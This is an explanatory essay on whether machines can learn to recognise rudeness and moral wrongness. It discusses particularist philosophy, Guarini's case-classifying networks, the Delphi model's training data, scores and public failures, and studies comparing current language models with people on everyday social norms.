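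McDowell himself attributes the similarity among rude acts to how we respond to them. This blocks the argument that the acts themselves must share a pattern, but it also gives a learner something new to study, since people's responses are facts too. An anthropologist who cares nothing for manners could ask villagers what makes them feel slighted, and she would probably become good at predicting it. Defenders of McDowell could answer that she is no longer an outsider, because asking what people mind, and why, is how one starts to understand their attitude.

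### Is "rude" any worse off than "horse"?

Väyrynen questions whether the difficulty has anything to do with evaluation. The examples of cruelty and kindness show at most that nobody can say which acts are cruel or kind without using those concepts. He thinks the same is true of many non-evaluative words. Philosophers have notorious trouble analysing even "horse" and "red" in other terms, and it seems that one must understand "painful" to specify which things are painful.

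He also gives examples from biology. Disabling a gene may not affect how a bodily structure develops, because other genes can do the same job, but removing a few cells may badly disrupt it. A structure can therefore keep its role in the body while the processes underneath it change. Biologists classify such structures without necessarily having an equivalent description at the level of genes and molecules.

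The comparison depends on separating a weak version of the shapelessness claim from a strong one. On the weak version, no non-evaluative pattern is part of the meaning of "rude". On the strong version, rude acts have no such pattern at all, even one that a long investigation might reveal. Only the strong version would mean there is no pattern to find, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. The boldest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative words are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that the claim is false for all he knows.

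A machine may be able to learn to recognise rudeness even though the word is hard to define. Software recognises horses in photographs although nobody has given it a definition of a horse. But a photograph usually shows enough of the animal, whereas a written account of a dinner may leave out the tone of voice or the old quarrel that made a remark rude. These missing facts would make rudeness hard to infer even if rude acts had a simple pattern.

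### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The dispute involves four different claims: that the facts settle whether an act is rude, that rude acts share a pattern, that a machine could learn the pattern, and that someone could write it down. Each party's position depends on a different combination of these claims.

| Claim | Jackson, Pettit and Smith | McDowell | A developer who wants a model to recognise rudeness |
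|---|---|---|---|
| The facts fix the verdict | Rely on it as a premise | Accepts it | Needs it, plus a description that includes the relevant facts |
| A non-evaluative pattern exists | Argue that it must | Says it need not | Needs only a rough pattern in the cases that come up |
| A learner can pick up the pattern from examples | Use it to explain how people learn words | Doubts it for someone who ignores what insiders care about | Needs it, but can include evaluative words in the examples |
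| Someone can write the pattern as a rule | Don't need it | Denies that competence depends on it | Doesn't need it |

The facts could determine every verdict without any pattern, if each possible act simply had its own verdict. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) explains that supervenience, the principle that acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, seems to guarantee some true generalisations linking complete descriptions to verdicts. Particularists and generalists usually refuse to call these generalisations moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A pattern could also exist but be too intricate for anyone to learn from the available examples.

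Whether someone can write the pattern down as a rule depends on how long the rule may be. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a rule surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. A rule that filled 1,000 encyclopedia volumes would not be surveyable. But he calculates that 200 million lines of computer code, roughly the size of one version of the Debian operating system, would fill about that many volumes, and computers run Debian without difficulty. So a machine might still be able to use a rule that is too long for people to reason with.

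In one sense, a trained network is already such a rule, because its adjusted numbers and the arithmetic performed on them determine an answer for any description. But the answers might be wrong, and nobody could learn why the silent guest was rude by reading the numbers.

### Jack, Jill and the moral case classifier

Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, still thinks moral questions have right answers. When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged him to explain how anyone could learn those answers without principles, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. Such a network might learn from a set of cases and then judge new ones without using a moral rule.

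Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built small networks to examine this suggestion. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes one that sorts cases into permissible and impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die, and most cases also give a motive, a consequence or both. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, but the act is permissible if Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent people are saved.

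The network receives each case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the values of its 24 internal units and feeds them back in with the next phrase, so it can build up a representation of the whole case. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. During training, the network had to classify each case while the phrases were still arriving, because some networks never learned the cases when they had to classify them only at the end.

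He reports the test results for two kinds of case in detail. The training set included four cases of killing someone and thereby gaining freedom from an imposed burden, all labelled impermissible, and four of allowing someone to die with the same result, all labelled permissible. The test set contained 33 cases of each kind, with other details varied. The network classified all 66 in line with its training.

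Guarini then tested what the network had learned. It classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible, although he had never directly trained it on such cases. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". He concluded that killing moved the output towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden moved it towards "permissible", with killing having the larger effect.

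Guarini found further evidence in the network's internal units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where cases that the network treats as similar lie close together. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that would otherwise keep her in bed for nine months. The network classified this as impermissible, but the case lay closer to the permissible group, by a measure of distance that allows for the spread of each group. According to Guarini, the features in Jill's favour pulled the case towards the permissible group, even though the killing decided the output.

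Guarini therefore thinks the network doesn't support Dancy. Nobody had programmed it with a principle, but its behaviour is easiest to describe using what philosophers call contributory standards. Under a contributory standard, a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, though its weight may vary and other features may outweigh it. He argues that if killing had no usual direction, a system would have to store each case separately and would have no basis for judging a new one. This is close to the argument from learning, with a machine in place of the child.

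The experiment shows that a network can learn to reach verdicts on new cases without anyone stating a rule. It is much weaker evidence about McDowell's outsider. Guarini had already chosen which features to include, so the network never had to learn that motives matter and the colour of Jack's coat doesn't. Some of the phrases, such as "the innocent" and "imposed burden", arguably contain part of the evaluation. The test cases also recombined the same small stock of phrases, whereas the guest who says goodbye to everyone but the host introduces something new. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) later applied a system called Delphi to a far wider range of situations.

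### Moral skill as trained perception

Guarini's analysis builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Churchland, who has argued since the 1980s that networks learn by dividing up spaces of this kind. Churchland thinks moral knowledge is largely skill at recognising cases. A child sees many cases of sharing, teasing and cheating and hears what adults call them. The connections in her brain gradually change until she can recognise a new case of cheating much as she would a familiar face. Any rules she later recites are rough summaries of what she can already recognise.

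McDowell also compares moral knowledge to perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his description of a good person as someone "who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". But his account and Churchland's suggest different things about machines, because McDowell ties the ability to an upbringing within a shared outlook, while Churchland ties it to training that changes the connections in a network, which an artificial network can also undergo.

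A judgment made at a glance can still follow a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue that a reliable moral skill is possible only if the cases are sufficiently patterned. They think there must be a limited number of considerations that can count as reasons, and of further facts that can cancel or enable those reasons in regular ways.

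Critics reply that this assumes too much about how far the skill extends. A person's judgement might be excellent in ordinary life but fail in completely new circumstances, in which case we need to assume a regularity only in ordinary life. This view of manners seems more realistic, since someone who is never rude at home may well blunder at her first funeral abroad.

### What a successful language model would prove

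If a language model judged new, neutrally worded cases of rudeness as well as a well-mannered person does, it would have done so without being given a rule. That would answer Garfield's demand for a short, clear pattern, at least for machines. It would also show that descriptions of everyday acts are regular enough for a learner with the right background to use.

A language model's success at predicting which acts people call rude would be compatible with McDowell's claim that only someone acquainted with an evaluative outlook can predict how its words are used. McDowell's outsider tries to predict the word while ignoring what people care about. A language model learns from text that is full of the evaluative outlook, since people in it complain about slights, apologise for them and argue over whether they were slights at all.

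Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would say that such text is enough to teach the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that the meaning of a concept such as justice lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. If they are right, a model is more like a well-read foreigner than McDowell's outsider. That would explain how a model could judge rudeness correctly even if rude acts were shapeless, though it leaves open whether the model understands rudeness.

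Evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the question either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can use a simple calculation to identify moral categories from a model's internal numerical values. This suggests that models can form moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision, although the review warns that these can be brittle and biased. Even without such supervision, models still learn from moral vocabulary, which is common in the ordinary text they train on.

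A fairer test of McDowell's claim would remove evaluative language from the training text. Researchers would then show the model descriptions of acts, using a meaningless symbol to mark those that people would call rude, and see whether it could mark new ones. They could easily delete "rude" and "snub", but it would be harder to decide about "she apologised" or "he went red and left the room", which report facts but also reveal much about what people mind. If the researchers kept such sentences, McDowell's defenders could say that the model had learned the outlook from them, but removing them would also remove facts on which rudeness depends.

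Neither result would be conclusive. The model might fail only because it had seen too few examples. Success on everyday cases would make a rough pattern very likely, but it wouldn't disprove the strong version of shapelessness, which covers every possible rude act, because no test could include them all.

A developer doesn't have to resolve this, because she can leave evaluative words in the training text. The dispute matters to her mainly when customs change faster than people write about them. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) describes a hope that models could fill gaps in what they have learned because truths are connected, and he asks whether this can work for normative questions. Suppose a guest wears glasses with a built-in camera to dinner. A model trained on little text about such glasses has to judge whether wearing them is more like checking a phone,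 staring at people or wearing ordinary glasses. A pattern in older cases may help, but the other guests may not yet agree on whether wearing them is rude.

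## What happened when a model was trained on people's verdicts?

Guarini's network handled only cases about Jack and Jill, built from a small stock of phrases. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on people's verdicts about everyday acts, from ignoring a phone call to wearing pyjamas to a party. They also put a demonstration online, where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published their final account in 2025.

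Jiang and colleagues taught Delphi by example because they thought a machine would struggle to apply general rules, which often conflict in real cases. For instance, the rules against lying and against hurting people conflict when the truth would hurt a loved one's feelings. They also didn't think scientists alone should decide which moral principles to build in.

### Where the verdicts came from

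The researchers assembled their collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets. Nearly nine in ten of its 1.7 million examples come from Social Chemistry 101. That dataset is built on 104,000 short situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of five-sentence stories. One of the forums is "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Paid online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about the situations. Each rule joins a judgement, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues separated the two and trained Delphi to produce the judgement when given the action.

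They made about 1.45 million examples from these rules by presenting them in several forms. The action could appear alone, with the situation that prompted it, or as a question. They also turned the rules into statements for Delphi to accept or reject. For example, a program changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and the correct answer was "no, it is kind". The 1.7 million examples therefore come from far fewer separate human judgements.

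Moral Stories supplied another 144,000 examples. Its writers started from a norm in Social Chemistry and made up a short story with one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it. ETHICS supplied 21,000, based on scenes of one or two sentences that its creators kept uncontroversial. Social Bias Frames supplied 28,000, based on social media posts that workers had marked as offensive or harmless. The remaining 28,000 were comparisons between two acts. The researchers later set these comparisons aside because they didn't want people to use Delphi to compare acts.

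Almost all the judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe them as mainly educated, white and American.

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Before the moral training, it had extra practice on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues thought this would help, because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. But a version without the extra practice did almost as well. Training on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours. The trained model labels each act good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a few words such as "it's rude".

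### How often Delphi agreed with people

Jiang and colleagues quote a figure of 92.8% for Delphi on held-out examples. This matches the average of two scores in their 2022 results, one for Delphi's answers to descriptions and one for its answers to statements. They took 1,000 answers of each kind and had three online workers vote on whether each answer was plausible. The table gives these scores alongside automatic ones, which compare Delphi's labels with those in the Norm Bank. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was given 30 solved examples before answering in this comparison.

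| What the score counts | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: label is right (good, discretionary or bad) | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Descriptions: label is right (bad or not bad) | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Descriptions: workers find the answer plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Statements: label is right (agree or disagree) | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
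| Statements: workers find the answer plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

Delphi scores much higher on every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. GPT-3's labels for the descriptions are barely better than always guessing the same label, yet workers found most of its written answers plausible.

None of these scores measures how well Delphi distinguishes rudeness from other faults. The automatic scores count "it's rude" and "it's wrong" as the same answer because both are negative. When the researchers asked about mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour, Delphi called it rude. It was right to disapprove, but most people would probably object to the theft before the rudeness.

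Without solved examples, later general models scored higher than GPT-3 had, but still below Delphi. Jiang and colleagues report 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4. GPT-3 had scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30, so with examples it did slightly better than the much stronger GPT-4 did without them. This suggests that part of the task is learning how these particular workers tend to answer, and Delphi had over a million examples to learn that from. GPT-4 is also several generations old. GPT-5 closely predicted Americans' ratings of everyday scenes in the study by Strimling and colleagues, so the gap may well have narrowed, although those ratings are a different test.

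Delphi's accuracy also depended little on the amount of training. Training on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400, gave 86.9% accuracy, and training on all of them gave 93.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching because ordinary training doesn't let them fully predict people's judgements. The 86.9% seems to be partly evidence against this, because a model that needs so few examples has probably learned most of what it needs from ordinary text, and the examples mainly show it what kind of answer to give.

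The kind of training example also mattered. A model trained on bare acts such as "speaking" scored 87.1%. A model trained on a set one-seventh the size, which also included fuller descriptions such as "speaking loudly in a library", scored 89.7%. This is to be expected, since whether an act is rude usually depends on the circumstances.

### One more detail

Jiang and colleagues were proudest of how Delphi handled small changes to a description. These are some of their own examples:

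| Description | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meatball | It's rude |
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |

The meatball example shows what a model needs in order to infer rudeness. The phrase "throwing a meatball" expresses no disapproval, and a meatball is softer than a metal ball, so Delphi must have learned from somewhere that people mind when others throw food.

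To test this more systematically, the researchers wrote 259 situations, starting from simple acts and adding or changing details. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. GPT-3 scored 72.6% with 30 solved examples and 75.4% with three. Jiang and colleagues report a 16.1-point lead for Delphi, which is measured against the lower GPT-3 score. They say that GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as they added details. For example, both models disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi changed its verdict when the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

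According to the 2025 article, whenever a detail was added to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction as people's. When the size of the shift also had to match, Delphi agreed with people 74.5% of the time. This is impressive for a model of that period, but the situations were only a phrase long, and the people who built Delphi wrote them.

People who want to know whether a friend was rude usually describe what happened in more than a short phrase. The full ETHICS benchmark includes everyday scenarios from Reddit of up to six paragraphs, which the researchers had left out of the Norm Bank. After 100 practice examples, Delphi scored 81.0% on the benchmark's everyday-morality task and 69.0% on a harder version, both well below its scores on short phrases.

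### What the public found

Visitors to the online demonstration soon found descriptions that produced absurd verdicts. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 TechRadar headline about the chatbot justifying the sacrifice of colonists to create a biological weapon "if it creates jobs". In the researchers' own test, Delphi labelled genocide wrong, but "okay" if it creates jobs.

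Jiang and colleagues list many other mistakes. Delphi rated practising the drums as fine at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It also rated telling someone to "break a leg" as rude, apparently because of a literal reading of the phrase. In one of the 2021 examples, it gave wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party the label "bad" and the contradictory comment "It's expected".

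Delphi's judgments of manners abroad were patchy. It treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, which the researchers count as correct. But it also treated eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive.

To look for bias against groups of people, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall disagreement rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world,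 where poor people's rights often go unprotected.

The test covers only explicit statements about rights, so it would miss prejudice that shows up in other ways. Jiang and colleagues mention that one user query Delphi got wrong was about "black people walking towards you at night".

The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, online workers checked and corrected Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the demonstration, and the researchers added these corrections to the training data for a new version. The new version disagreed with 0.7% of the statements about rights, down from 1.3%.

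The other repair combined Delphi with explicit rules. The combined system splits a description into parts, rewords it in several ways and collects Delphi's verdict on each piece. It adds verdicts from simple rules based on ten moral principles proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then discards verdicts that contradict the rest and takes a majority vote. The system correctly classified "mass genocide for greater good" as wrong, which Delphi had failed to do. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. A few explicit rules apparently help when unusual wording misleads the network, but slightly reduce accuracy in ordinary cases.

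### When the description gives the verdict away

Some of the Norm Bank's wording already implies the verdict, as "she snubbed the host" does. The clearest examples are the statements that Delphi had to accept or reject. To reject "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", Delphi only has to notice that the verdict doesn't fit. Its 98.0% on such statements shows a good command of words like "kind" and "rude", but not an ability to infer a verdict from a neutral account. These statements account for half of the 92.8% average.

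The descriptions of acts are better evidence, but many of them also contain clues to the verdict. In Social Chemistry, the same person wrote the action and the judgement in a single sentence, so the judgement could easily have influenced the wording of the action. The Norm Bank contains phrases such as "ostracizing a new coworker" and "take advantage of people", which already imply wrongdoing. Another example is about changing plans "if there's a good reason", which hardly anyone would object to.

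Other descriptions are completely neutral. To judge that running a blender at 5am is rude, a model has to connect blenders with noise and 5am with people asleep nearby. Delphi also called wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral rude, which requires similar connections.

The main scores don't separate neutral descriptions from loaded ones, whose wording implies the verdict. If, hypothetically, half of the descriptions were loaded and Delphi labelled 99% of those correctly, its overall score of 93.5% would mean that it labelled 88% of the neutral half correctly. That would still be good, but noticeably worse than the overall score. To measure the model's actual accuracy on neutral descriptions, researchers could ask one group of people to rewrite the descriptions in neutral words and a different group to judge the new versions, then test the model on those.

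Some of Delphi's mistakes suggest that it responded to the tone of the words. It correctly said that killing "a cute bear" was wrong, but misjudged killing "an ugly bear". Jiang and colleagues also noticed that adding harmless phrases that usually accompany good deeds could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, as "creates jobs" did with genocide.

But Delphi had learned something about conduct beyond the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. It accepted killing a bear to save a child but not exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child, although both descriptions end with the same reassuring words. In a story-writing experiment, a small language model repeatedly proposed five possible next sentences, and Delphi picked the most acceptable one, until the story was complete. For comparison, another program picked sentences by how positive they sounded. Readers gave Delphi's stories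 higher scores for care towards others (51.3 against 39.3) and for how things turned out for the characters (64.2 against 51.0).

### Is an average opinion a moral judgement?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, however accurate the model becomes. They argue that such a model can at best imitate the people who supplied its training data, as they were when they supplied it. They published an early version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, in November 2021, a month after Delphi's release.

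Talat and colleagues compare averaging people's moral verdicts with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but anyone can check an ox's weight. They deny that moral questions have answers of that sort, so they see no reason to treat the average verdict as correct. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people share it. A model trained on verdicts from those areas could reproduce the prejudice as moral judgment. Majorities have also been wrong, as they were about slavery, and people changed their minds by arguing. Averaging existing opinions adds nothing to such arguments, and nobody is answerable for the result, because no single person holds the combined view.

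Talat and colleagues add that many of the verdicts aren't moral. Delphi said "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. It said "you shouldn't" about both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, although the first is a matter of religious rules and the second of health. Its verdict on the metal ball, "It's dangerous", is similar. The overall score mixes these different kinds of verdict, which is another reason not to read too much into it when assessing how well Delphi judges rudeness.

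In the 2022 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi only describes opinions. They distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad", which reports a belief, from "abandoning babies is bad", which tells people how to behave. The World Values Survey has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981, and reporting them doesn't mean its researchers endorse them. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's answers can be read the same way and that nobody should use them as advice.

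Talat and colleagues had argued that this separation is impossible, because to call an act wrong is to say how the world ought to be, whatever the developers intend. The comparison with surveys seems a weaker defense of Delphi than its creators suggest. A survey names the population and gives the share of people who hold each view, whereas Delphi's users saw "it's rude", which is how a person would express her own verdict. An answer such as "most of our American raters would call this rude" would have avoided much of the difficulty.

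The two sides also disagree about whether conflicting verdicts are a problem. Talat and colleagues say that a variety of views is useful for describing what people think, but that a model meant to give moral guidance would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions. They appeal to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for shared principles by collecting many people's judgements about cases. He later added that principles of justice should be used to correct those judgements. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't do this.

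The objection to averaging people's verdicts is much stronger for wrongness than for rudeness, because rudeness depends more on what bothers the people who are there. Delphi gives both kinds of verdict in the same few words, so users can't tell from the answer how much the majority's opinion should count.

The researchers came to describe Delphi more modestly. Their 2021 summary opens with the question of what it would take "to teach a machine to behave ethically". The 2025 article describes Delphi as a system for predicting "the moral judgements of US participants", and the results support this description much better.

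## How closely do current models match people in one society?

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi specifically to predict Americans' verdicts on everyday acts. General chatbots weren't built for that task, but by 2025 the best of their estimates of the average American rating of an act were closer to that average than almost any individual American's own rating. Strimling and colleagues found this using the survey from the earlier GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 example.

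### 555 everyday scenes

The survey pairs each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, giving 555 scenes. The behaviours include belching, flirting, reading and waving to a friend, and the situations include a bus, a church, a family dinner and a job interview. There were also 555 participants, all living in the United States, and each rated 50 scenes in January 2023.

Crossing the two lists makes the test harder, because a model can't do well just by knowing which behaviours people generally dislike. Kissing, for example, is fine on a date but not at a job interview. Descriptions such as "talk on the phone in church" also contain little wording that judges the behaviour, unlike many in Delphi's training data.

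Strimling and colleagues asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated the scene, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface, and told the model to give only the number. They put every scene to every model five times and averaged the answers.

They then measured how far each participant's ratings were from the group averages, and counted how many participants each model beat.

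| Model | Mean absolute error (points) | People beaten, decimals allowed | People beaten, whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary gives the first figure for GPT-4.5 and the second for the other three, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look larger than it was. The last column is a fairer comparison because participants could only answer in whole numbers. By that measure, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5.

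The models explained between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variance in the average ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 often gave the same few ratings, such as 2.35 and 7.85, which probably reduced its accuracy.

### Reading in church

Some of the models' estimates were still far off. The scenes below are among the ten that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, so the list may leave out the other models' worst mistakes.

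| Scene | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

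Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture, whereas three of the models interpreted it as reading privately during the service. The same explanation works for reading in class, which could mean following the textbook or hiding a novel under the desk. In both cases, the models may have correctly judged the behavior they assumed but guessed wrong about details the description left out. A longer description would probably have prevented this mistake.

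GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, and none of the newer models repeated it. The reason for the error is unclear. Perhaps GPT-4.5 treated the wave as pointless when nobody else is in the room, while people pictured a friend at the door or on a video call.

The two errors about the movies seem more like mistakes about what bothers people. All four models rated kissing in a cinema as more acceptable than people did. The researchers suspect this is because films and novels often show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom mention the person in the next seat. The models also rated mumbling as less acceptable than people did. The word sounds negative, but mumbling is about the most considerate way to speak in a cinema.

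### An uneven contest

The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate a scene 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so every participant is off by 3, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error, so it scores better than every participant.

The survey's standard errors allow a rough estimate of how far individual ratings fall from the average. Each scene had about 40 ratings and a typical standard error of 0.32, so the standard deviation of individual ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, was about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, roughly twice the models' error. That distance would be the same even if everyone knew public opinion perfectly but reported their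 own view.

If people mostly report a shared norm when they give ratings, as Strimling and colleagues argue, the 1.6 points mainly reflect people's mistakes about that norm. But the researchers acknowledged that a fairer test would give people the same task as the models.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), used the same 555 scenes to compare how well six models and 320 people could estimate what Americans would say on average. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each scene were simply right or wrong, although they were asked for a population average.

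So the models' advantage doesn't come only from the uneven task. Part of the remaining advantage may still come from skill with numbers rather than knowledge of manners. Someone may know that most people dislike phone calls on a bus, and that some don't care, without being able to turn this into a rating of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 9.

### Why adding people helps

The follow-up also found that averaging several people's estimates made them much more accurate, while averaging several models' estimates hardly helped. Combinations of people and models did substantially better than either alone.

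If one person guesses too high and another too low, averaging their guesses partly cancels the errors. But the models tend to be wrong in the same direction, as they were about kissing at the movies, so averaging leaves the error in place.

The 2025 study shows how strong this tendency is. Between pairs of its four models, the correlations between errors ran from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. Suppose that *n* estimators make errors of the same typical size, with no general tendency to guess high or low, and that any two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then the individual error multiplied by

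√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

When the correlation between models' errors (ρ) is 0.49, averaging four models reduces the error to 79% of a single model's, and it cannot fall below 70% however many similar models are averaged. If the errors were unrelated, averaging four models would halve the error. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.05 (an invented figure), averaging 40 people's estimates would cut the error by nearly three quarters.

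Some of the overlap between models comes from chance variation in the survey. When 40 participants happen to be unusually strict about a scene, every model seems to have guessed too high. Given the size of the standard errors, this probably accounts for only about 0.1 of each correlation. Strimling and colleagues think the rest may reflect limits on what anyone can learn about manners from text alone. Similar training text or ambiguous scenes could also explain it.

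The group of people also had a built-in advantage, because the correct answer was an average of people's opinions. If many of the 320 people gave roughly their own opinion, averaging their answers nearly repeated the survey.

Mixed groups can also do well when the right answer doesn't depend on opinion. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that groups combining doctors with language models outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. But adding people doesn't always help. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested people and models on headlines likely to bring out ethnic and gender bias. Voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61.1% and the models' from 61% to 65.2%. A simple average of everyone scored between the two groups, and only mixtures with carefully chosen models beat the best models alone.

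Asking a second chatbot whether an email sounds rude is therefore a weak check on the first one's answer. Asking a colleague is probably a better check, even if the colleague is less accurate than either chatbot.

### Tact and reasonableness

Researchers have also compared models with people on situational judgement tests, which employers use to find out whether applicants can handle people. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave one of these tests to five chatbots and compared their answers with those of 276 people who had applied to become pilots. According to Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, each of the 12 scenarios offered four possible responses, and the task was to pick the best and the worst, as judged by a panel of 109 experts.

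All five chatbots did at least as well as the applicants, and Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the assistant from you.com did better. When a chatbot missed the best response, it usually chose the second best. Google's Gemini was less consistent, sometimes rating the same response best in one run and worst in another. These are 2024 models, so current ones may well be more consistent. The test asks for the most effective response, which is not always the most tactful, since a blunt answer can sometimes solve a problem. Mittelstädt warns that the right answers depend heavily on culture, and that the chatbots' scores measure agreement with Western judgements.

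Six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, according to *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*. The human average was 56%, but that figure comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, not from the same experiment.

The evidence is more mixed for "reasonable", the word courts use most often when they judge conduct. When people say how long a reasonable delay is, their answers tend to fall between what they think is usual and what they think is ideal. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the others gave the ideal one.

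The question closest to manners asked how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them. On this question, the researchers found no significant difference between models and people in the size, spread or overall pattern of the answers. The same was true of only one other question, about construction delays. On most of the rest, the models' answers differed reliably from people's but overlapped with them a good deal.

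A few differences were large. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought an employer could bar a former employee from working for competitors for 6 months, compared with 12 months in the models' answers. People wanted a carmaker to spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%. Patel and colleagues see signs that the models' answers lean towards governments and companies. The answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track human judgements. That seems fair for most of the questions, but the ninefold difference over detention is a serious exception.

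The models may sometimes have been recalling a rule instead of judging. Nearly all of them said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, whereas people's answers varied. Several American states use 24 hours as a standard notice period, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. Patel and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. That is plausible for inappropriate comments, but less so for the questions about landlords and deportation. Everyday manners have fewer official numbers for a model to recall.

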